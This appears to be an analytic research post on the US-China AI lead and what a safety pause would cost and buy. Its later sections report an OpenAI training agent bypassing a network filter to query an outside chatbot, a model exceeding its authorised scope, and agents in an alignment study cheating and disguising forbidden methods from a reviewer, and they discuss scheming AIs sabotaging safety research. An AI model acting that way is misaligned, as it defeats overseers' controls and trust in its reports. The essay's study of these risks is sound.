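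The lowest estimates followed the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held. An index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave these views some support. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Kimi K3, and the older of those two was five weeks old. On Epoch's index, though, Kimi K3 was more than four months behind.

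By November the discussion had reversed, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the gap could grow to nine months, after the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies made their models harder to copy. That forecast assumes copying gets much harder, and the article gives no method for the estimate. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months for China's best models. Those figures are better guides to the gap in the autumn of 2026.

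Sources disagree on whether the gap is growing. CAISI described it as widening, the UK institute described it as narrowing, and The Decoder found it holding steady when it compared Artificial Analysis's scores. Chinese labs release so few major models a year that one good model can reverse the apparent trend.

### How a gap can be "closed" and seven months long

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 called the gap between the US and China "effectively closed". According to Business Today, it found that Anthropic's best model led China's best by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the 3% figure came from LiveBench, a benchmark on which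 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

These percentages compare scores, while Epoch and CAISI measure time. To turn one into the other, you need to know how fast the best models are improving on the test:

months behind = score gap ÷ points gained per month

Epoch AI calculates that the best models' scores on its index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. In its data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads with 162.5, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, has 157.3. At 1.17 points a month, the gap of 5.15 points is a lead of 4.4 months. At 15 points a year, it would be 4.1 months.

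That gap is also 3.2% of Claude Fable 5's score, so it is correct to describe the two models as either 3.2% or over four months apart on the same index. The percentage means very little on its own, because Epoch chose where to put 130 and 150 on its scale and could have chosen other numbers.

Converting the LiveBench gap of 2.3 points into months requires knowing how fast the top score is rising. If it rises by half a point a month, DeepSeek is almost five months behind, and if it rises by two points a month, DeepSeek is a little over one month behind. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a small gap there is weak evidence that anyone has caught up. In November, just after Artificial Analysis revised its index, the best American model scored 65 on it and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower.

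Converting points to months gives only a rough estimate, even on Epoch's index. According to another comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal almost seven months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

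The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models first passed the lower figure seven months before Kimi K3 came out and the upper figure about three months before, so the estimated four-month lead could be between about three and seven months.

### The lag depends on the day

A more direct way to measure the lead is to look up when American models first passed a Chinese model's score. The top American score rose from 156.2 on 5 February 2026 to 158.6 on 5 March, passing Kimi K3's 157.3.

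| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Score | When the best US score passed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 7.1 to 7.9 months |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 February to 5 March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 February to 5 March 2026 | 5.9 to 6.8 months |

China's lag fell by almost three months when Moonshot released Kimi K3, then grew by a month every month until the next good release. Estimates made in the week of a big Chinese launch therefore show the lag at its shortest. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But the same article reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by September.

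The average gap is more useful than the latest low point to a leader deciding whether to pause. A pause of several months would probably include at least one Chinese release, so the leader should also expect the measured gap to drop suddenly, which might frighten it into restarting early.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these estimates use release dates, which can understate the true lead, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argued about OpenAI's o1. The correction depends on both sides:

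true lead = gap between releases + months the US company held its model − months the Chinese company held its model

Release dates measure the lead accurately if both sides wait equally long before releasing their models. But according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven and estimates the true lead at about nine. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is based instead on an expected fall in copying.

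The two-month correction is the author's personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it. It is also likely to change. If American companies start testing dangerous models for an extra six months before release, Chinese models will seem to catch up on every public index even if the true lead stays the same. It would then be a mistake to cite the index as proof that caution is making American companies lose the race.

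### Tuned models and uneven skills

Developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says mild forms of this are standard practice at many companies, which buy training data for the tests where they are behind. It treats GLM-5.3's scores as genuine but says the model is probably narrower than its American competitors. If a follower tunes its models this way, its scores will make it look closer to the leader than it is on tasks the benchmarks don't cover.

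American companies also report higher scores than independent testers do. SPAR (2026), a research programme in AI safety, compared developers' published scores with independent ones for 194 pairs. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Comparing two companies' own scores is therefore less misleading than comparing a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two Claude models that were three weeks and two months old, while CAISI placed it level with one that was six months old, though Z.ai was describing coding and CAISI overall ability.

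Companies also choose which test results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

Independent tests of the same model give very different pictures too:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, scored by users' preferences | 1,679 | 1,631 |
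| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard maths | About 39% | Close to 90% for some |
| Cyberattack ability, tested by the UK and US institutes | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |

The Decoder reports the first two results, and Shen (2026) reports the third in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A single figure for the lead averages out these differences. SPAR finds that the measured gap varies almost fivefold with the choice of metric.

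The skill that matters most in an intelligence explosion is AI research, and none of these tests measures it directly. Coding is probably the closest skill they do measure, and Chinese models are relatively strong at it, so the lead in AI research could be shorter than the average lead. But the results on hard maths suggest it could be longer, so the evidence is inconclusive.

### Compute

A benchmark tests one copy of a model, but how much a country can do with a model also depends on how many copies it can run. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. If both groups of companies had the same model and used the same share of their chips for research, the American companies could run about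 16 times as many copies of it doing research.

80,000 Hours says the United States *makes* about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies narrow the difference with American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work. The cards are meant for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits. Their largest source of American computing power is renting, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. If the new US rules on renting hold, the ratio of 16 should rise. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has already delayed its releases for lack of chips.

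This advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind, roughly twice the measured lag. The measured lag is shorter largely because Chinese companies learn from American models.

The national ratio overstates any one American company's advantage because several companies share the American chips. If China pooled its chips in one project, as it does in *AI 2027*, the leading American company's advantage could be much smaller than the national ratio.

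### The lead of a single American company

No American company is close to seven months ahead of all the others. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A company can stay in first place longer by replacing its own model. For example, OpenAI led from December 2025 to June 2026 with four models in a row, until Anthropic overtook it with Claude Fable 5.

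This is how the leading American companies and Moonshot stood in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, with the gaps converted at 14 points a year:

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
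| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was about three weeks, which is far smaller than the margin of error. A company in that position can't count on staying first if it pauses for even a month, however far behind China is. The three-month repair in *AI 2027* is about four times as long as that lead.

The United States is in a much better position if only one company pauses. OpenAI would still have kept the country almost four months ahead of China if Anthropic had paused, and Anthropic would have kept it a little over four months ahead if OpenAI had paused.

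But if both had stopped, the best model still being improved would have been about as likely to be Chinese as American, because Moonshot and Google DeepMind were practically level, with xAI and Meta a little behind. The two most advanced developers held the whole American lead over China at that time, so a voluntary pause by both would have used it up almost as fast as a pause by the whole industry. This compares only released models, though, and Google may have had something much better in-house.

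### How the scenarios compare

*AI 2027* put the Chinese developer about six months behind in the middle of 2026. On Epoch's index the lag was between four and eight months that summer, depending on the day, so this forecast was accurate. The scenario was less accurate about the leader's American competitors, which it put three to nine months behind in late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index in November 2025, and OpenAI retook it 23 days later.

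The two-month lead at the time of the scenario's vote depends on the theft of Agent-2's weights, so today's measurements can't confirm or refute it. They suggest that two months is too pessimistic if there is no theft. By simple subtraction, a country that is seven months ahead could spend three months on the repair and still be four months ahead. If it started the repair on the day its rival released a model like Kimi K3, it would finish little more than one month ahead.

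*AI 2027* also gave China more compute than it seems to have. In the scenario, American companies have seven times as much as DeepCent in August 2027, compared with an estimated 16 times in reality.

Sacks's figure of six to nine months and Anthropic's "at least several months" both fit the evidence well. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for would be much longer than Chinese models' average lag since 2023, although their largest lag, 14 months, falls within that range.

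### What would settle the dispute

A better test could narrow most of this disagreement. An independent group would need to test both countries' models on private problems that no developer had trained on, including tasks from real AI research. The group would report the gap in months and date each model from when its developer first had it working. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could supply those dates for American companies.

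Nobody could do the same in China without Chinese cooperation. Outsiders would have to rely on released models and assume that Chinese companies hold little back. That assumption seems reasonable while the companies publish their best work quickly, but it would be badly wrong if the government started a secret project.

Even a perfect measurement would only describe the gap while both sides are working at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into what it produces at home and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs and espionage.

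## How much of the lead a pause uses up

If Chinese companies get part of their progress from American ones, an American pause would slow them too. The usual subtraction ignores this and counts a month of lead lost for every month of pause. Adding the rival's speed corrects it:

lead left = L − rP

A pause uses up r × P months of the lead, where P is the length of the pause in months and r is the rival's speed during the pause as a fraction of its usual speed. Suppose the United States has a lead of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average, and pauses for six. If Chinese companies carry on at their usual speed, r is 1 and one month of the lead is left. If they slow to half speed, r is 0.5 and four months are left. A lead of L months runs out after a pause of L ÷ r months, which is seven months in the first case and 14 in the second.

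Strictly, L is the time the rival would need to catch up at its usual speed. As scaling01 points out, that time has to be forecast, so this section uses the measured lag instead.

### What copying is worth

The main evidence on r is an estimate by the Institute for Progress of how much Chinese companies gain by distilling American models. According to ChinaTalk, the institute used past gains in capabilities from compute to estimate that the 16-to-1 American compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the few useful experiments on distillation to estimate that distilling American models shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that testers measure.

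A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months of lead. Distillation recovers two of those doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The estimate closely matches the measured lag, but it attributes the whole difference to distillation, even though Chinese companies also benefit from American research, theft and their own inventions. If these other factors matter, either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or compute is worth more than 13 months. ChinaTalk favors the second explanation. It notes that American companies pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks, which followers can often buy far more cheaply a few months later, and therefore suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

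The experiments also don't show how many months distillation saves a company building a model near the frontier. In one of them, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Building a model near the frontier takes far more data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the weaker model has already learned, and don't always improve it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese companies had used Anthropic's models for and judged the effect "very mixed".

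The institute's own figures have changed too. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published in August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the compute advantage at about 10 to 1 and the lead at about eight months. They said stopping distillation could add another seven months, for a total of 15. The earlier figures combine a smaller compute advantage with a larger lead. The seven months came from an industry estimate, and American companies want the government to act against copying. Saif Khan, a co-author, is also the expert who told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, so these sources are less independent than they seem.

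In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. This is a partial test of whether distillation is worth half a year, because if it is, the Chinese lag should now grow. Tom's Hardware reported in November that DeepSeek was having to deal with the restrictions. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips at around the same time, so if the lag does grow, it won't be clear which change caused it.

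mtslive's *America First* suggests measuring the dependence directly, by working out what share of each foreign release comes from the public abilities of American models. It also argues that if the share is large, the United States might slow the whole world's progress by slowing its own, but it calls this speculation. No one has yet published such a measure.

### Whether the rival slows down at once

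The estimate doesn't give r directly. Copying has kept Chinese companies closer to the front than they would be alone. ChinaTalk puts them roughly six to seven months behind with American help and 13 to 14 months behind without it. But copying has not made them permanently faster than American companies, since the gap has stayed at roughly seven months for years.

If the American lead were seven months with copying and 14 months without it, and every American company paused, Chinese companies would match the last American model after seven to 14 months. They could do so in 14 months through their own work alone, if they kept the same compute and efficiency. Copying could get them there sooner but no further, because there would be no better model to copy, so they would pull ahead only after 14 months.

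The American lead in between depends on how copying works. Copying may always close half of the remaining gap, in which case Chinese companies drop to half speed on the first day of the pause. Or it may keep them a fixed seven months ahead of where their own work would put them, for as long as somebody has a better model. In that case they continue at full speed for seven months, reach the last American model, and stay there until their own work catches up. The table gives the American lead under each assumption.

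| Length of the pause | Copying makes no difference | Copying closes half the gap | Copying is worth a fixed seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| 10 months | 3 months behind | 2 months | Level |
| 14 months | 7 months behind | Level | Level |

If the rival gains a fixed amount from copying, a pause of up to seven months uses up as much of the lead as it would if copying didn't matter. The rival's dependence on American models then helps the leader only by preventing the rival from overtaking it.

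Chinese companies would probably keep most of their speed at first, because a company seven months behind when the pause begins has seven months of better American models to learn from. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents usually arrive four to six months after a big American release, so even a complete American halt might not affect Chinese releases for several months.

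A pause would cut off rivals' supply of better models to learn from, but their chips would keep working. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken from American companies.

During a pause, followers would lose some kinds of help from the leader sooner than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers gossip or change jobs, and how a breakthrough at one company prompts others to try the same thing because they now know that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information. The leader would make fewer such discoveries during a pause, but followers would still be working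 through the earlier ones.

A leader planning a pause of a few months should therefore assume that r is close to 1 and treat anything lower as luck.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to expect a rival that distills the leader's models to get stuck near the front. AI Under Heaven reports that he banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation mostly reproduces what Claude can already do, so it might close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If other Chinese companies also stop distilling, they may fall further behind for a while, but an American pause would then slow them less.

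The same is true if American companies stop the copying. The lead might then grow to 14 months, but Chinese companies would already be working without help, so r would be 1 and they would still need 14 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Assuming that they would also slow to half speed, which gives 28 months, counts their dependence on copying twice.

All of this assumes that every leading American company pauses. If only one does, Chinese companies can keep learning from the others, so they have no reason to slow down.

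### Limits on compute and delays to releases

Few people propose a complete halt. The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought have set out ways the United States might slow down. In December 2026, ChinaTalk combined this kind of proposal with the institute's estimate to ask what would happen to Chinese AI. It concluded that slowing down while keeping the lead is easier than many people think, which strengthens the case for American regulation without an agreement with China.

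ChinaTalk first considers limits on what companies can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. It expects these limits to use up a good part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses proportionally less ground.

Based roughly on the institute's figures, if American companies gave up half of their compute, their advantage would fall from 16:1 to 8:1, a loss of one doubling. Their lead from compute would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If copying still erased half of that lead, the actual lead would be about five months instead of six and a half. Giving up three-quarters of their compute would leave an actual lead of a little over three months.

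These are the leads the two sides would eventually settle at. The calculation depends on a historical relationship between compute and capability, so it is of little use for judging a limit on automated research. If AI systems were about to make research ten times faster, and only Chinese companies could use them, the United States might lose its lead much faster than the compute figures imply. A shortage of chips would still hold China back, because automated researchers need chips to run on.

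Fist and colleagues would restrict only the automated research that poses severe risks, and move its talent and compute to safety work or to wider use of existing models. They point out that AI could still improve much faster under such a limit than it does today.

The second option is to delay each release longer. If copying gains China about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true lead to hold steady or perhaps widen.

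With a lead of seven months and an extra delay of six, the true lead stays at seven months if copying is worth a fixed amount, but grows to ten if copying always closes half the gap to the best *public* model. Chinese models would appear to be only one to four months behind on public tests.

ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose sales if they hold models back, but says those sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

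### Reasons the rival might not slow down

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models to copy them. In Beren's view, China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but Chinese companies prefer to copy models because it is cheaper and easier. Beren admits that Zyphra, the AI company where Beren works, has the same preference for the same reasons.

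Beren adds that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model learns mainly from its own attempts, and another model's answers only help it get started. DeepSeek showed that this help is optional by training a version of R1 to reason without any copied reasoning. The hard parts are building good practice tasks and checking the answers reliably, which a company has to work out for itself.

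Beren makes a convincing case that Chinese companies could manage without copying, but not that they could keep up the same speed. He concedes that DeepSeek's method was less efficient, and hiring experts is slower than querying a model. Those drawbacks matter most to companies short of chips and money. Chinese companies can also buy some of the practice tasks more cheaply because American companies bought them first.

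If copying is worth little, something else must explain why such a large compute advantage produces a lead of only about seven months. Chinese companies might use their chips better. DeepSeek has found ways to make models run more efficiently, and Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. ChinaTalk finds this explanation unconvincing. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why companies with less compute would make software discoveries faster than companies that can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. Still, compute may matter less than the institute assumes, in which case r would be close to 1 even in a long pause.

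Copying may also vary by skill. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can choose which skills to copy by choosing what to ask the model it copies from. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have relied on American models most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely on its own, and this is the skill in which they are closest to the frontier. A pause might therefore slow them most in the skill closest to AI research, though they would have the least catching up to do there.

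Theft of the leader's model would take months off L all at once, whatever r is. In an ordinary race the stolen model loses value as the leader moves on, but a leader that has paused stays level with the thief for the whole pause. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America's compute would keep a thief from fully closing the gap, but that is less reassuring during a pause, when the leader isn't using its compute to get ahead. A leader should improve its security before it pauses, and should not reduce it during the pause because less seems to be happening.

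A rival might also respond to a pause by speeding up, and China has some room to do so. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of one of Nvidia's top chips, the H200, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing could reverse this if the Americans paused, although Washington could also withdraw its approval. The Chinese government could also pool its companies' chips. By the institute's figures, doubling the compute of the best Chinese project would eventually gain it about 3.25 months. If the project gained all of that during a six-month pause and nothing else slowed it down, r would be about 1.5, and a seven-month American lead would become a deficit of about two months.

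Beijing has publicly rejected the idea of pacing. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology policy research, argues in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

China could still slow down for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Regulators might step in again when a Chinese model can hack as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted such a model by the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS expected it in February 2027. But rules on releases might not slow research inside Chinese companies, and an American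 leader would have to guess whether they did.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work after finding that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk in its upcoming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, while other work continued.

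OpenAI didn't lose its place because of the pause. At the start of September it was about three weeks behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167, or 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. But OpenAI had been testing Astra before the pause began, so any delay the pause caused would show up in later models.

OpenAI's revenue doesn't seem to have suffered either. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September. The second figure comes from unnamed sources, and a company's sales depend on much more than two weeks of training.

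The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where tool use includes browsing and running programs. It set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

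OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Shelving a release needn't slow development, but in this case much of the training had also stopped. The company may have lost sales, though no one has estimated how much. Investors don't seem to have minded, since a day later Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

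By then Anthropic was back in first place on Artificial Analysis's index with Claude Opus 5.5. It released that model on 22 September, too soon for OpenAI's wider pause to explain the change. In November Anthropic still led, with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI was still ahead of the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic stopped less of its work than OpenAI did. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

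No one has estimated the cost of any of the pauses in the way Anthropic has estimated the cost of its measures against copying. According to Hindustan Times, those measures might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. Reuters had reported annualised revenue of more than $65 billion at the end of July, so the loss could be roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

Pausing can also benefit the company that does it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Chips not used for training can serve customers instead, and American companies now spend more than half their computing on reinforcement learning and related methods. A company that pauses training while customers are waiting for capacity could earn more for a while, although it may have less to sell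 later.

We can't learn much from these pauses about how much lead a longer one would use up. Even if China kept moving at full speed, a two-week pause would use up only half a month of lead, which is much less than the uncertainty of several months in estimates of China's lag. OpenAI stopped only some of its training in August, when Anthropic was also holding back some of its own, so their ranking could have stayed the same even if both had lost time. Models that were nearly finished still came out.

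The pauses also provide almost no evidence about r, because Chinese companies had new American models to study throughout. Anthropic alone released two in September. Measuring how much China slows down when it has nothing new to copy would require all the leading American companies to stop releasing better models for longer than the four to six months a Chinese company usually takes to match one.

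## How much safety a few months can buy

A pause is worth the lost lead only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and nobody has measured how much it reduces that risk. The most commonly used figures come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt ranks his plans by political will and gives each a length of time for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team inside each company, which *The current bottleneck is political will* puts at about ten people. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

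He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E, about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. His figure for Plan C, from *AI 2040*, is about 20%. If Plans D and E add no time, these figures give a rough estimate of how much each stretch of added time lowers the risk.

| Step | Added time | Fall in risk | Fall per added month |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to D | None | 30 points | – |
| D to C | 2 to 9 months | 25 points | 3 to 12 points |
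| C to A | More than 9 years | 13 points | About 0.1 points |

The months in Plan C look far more valuable than the years after them. That is plausible, since a developer with little time would do the most useful things first. But the step from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 points without adding any time, because somebody is trying to reduce it. Part of the next 25 points must also come from greater effort, because a company willing to give up months of its lead would probably also give its safety team more people and compute.

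These are one person's tentative judgements. He has already raised his risk estimate for Plan A from 7% to 19% in *AI 2040*, because 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. On the newer estimate, the nine years after Plan C lower the risk by about one point. Two of his co-authors put the risk under Plan C 50 points higher than he does, so people who know the subject equally well disagree widely about how much a few months can reduce the risk.

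The case for pausing is still decent under Greenblatt's figures. In the earlier comparison, suppose that continuing carries a 45% risk and a pause that keeps the lead carries 20%. If a safe rival win is worth 0.3 and the rival's risk is also 45%, pausing is better as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 39%.

A developer could start with things it already knows how to do. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, says there is now "a list of 40 things" that don't seem that hard and would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will do. The organisation SaferAI gives Anthropic its highest score for managing risk, 35%, but a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. That wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough, so even two months could help.

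### The case for stopping late

A developer that pauses late can study systems close to the ones it fears, and those systems can do much of the research. A hundred researchers do 50 researcher-years of work in a six-month pause. If AI makes each of them ten times as productive, they do 500 researcher-years, which would take them five years without AI.

Plan C therefore has the fairly modest goal of producing AI systems that people can trust to continue the safety research, and then handing the work over to them. The company doesn't have to make superintelligence safe before the pause ends. Even so, Greenblatt expects a hasty and possibly "janky" handover.

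A developer that stops late also builds a dangerous system first. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes a hypothetical developer whose only aim is to reduce the risk of takeover, even if this requires dangerous actions. Building a risky system to study it could be one such action, but a developer that misjudged when to stop might have no safe system left to do the research.

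The AIs helping with safety research may be misaligned too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two others, lists three ways in which automated safety research could fail. A scheming AI could sabotage it. People and AIs together could fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe system.

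In this paper, Bowkis and his co-authors worry most about unnoticed errors, because they could happen even if the AI helpers were honest. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily judge. Faster helpers make this worse in one respect, because if AI systems produce five years' worth of research in six months, people have only six months to check it. The developer could fall back on weaker models that it trusts more, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1, but it would lose some of the speed that justified waiting.

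### What automated researchers can already do

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could train each of ten known faults out of a small open-weight model. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

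Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, try it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and share the score with the others. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents never saw the test questions, and for each fault the researchers kept one benchmark completely hidden. The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

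Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, agents told to start from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

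The repairs were far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. Agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. Monitors caught these, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they were doing.

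One trial came closer to what a company would do in a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its work, so the score probably makes the repair look better than it was.

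If a fault is known and easy to measure, two months is a long time to work on it. Harder faults may appear only in tasks that last for days, so each test of a repair would also take days. The table shows how many tests one machine could run in succession. Its last column assumes that retraining a large model and auditing it again takes two months, which is an invented figure.

| Length of pause | Half-hour tests | Five-day tests | Rounds of retraining |
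|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | About 2,900 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 months | About 8,800 | 36 | 3 |
| 12 months | About 17,500 | 73 | 6 |

More machines would allow more tests at once, but they don't help when each attempt depends on the results of the previous one. On these figures, a two-month pause leaves time for one serious attempt at retraining, and a six-month pause leaves time for a third attempt if the first two fail.

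### What the 2026 pauses fixed

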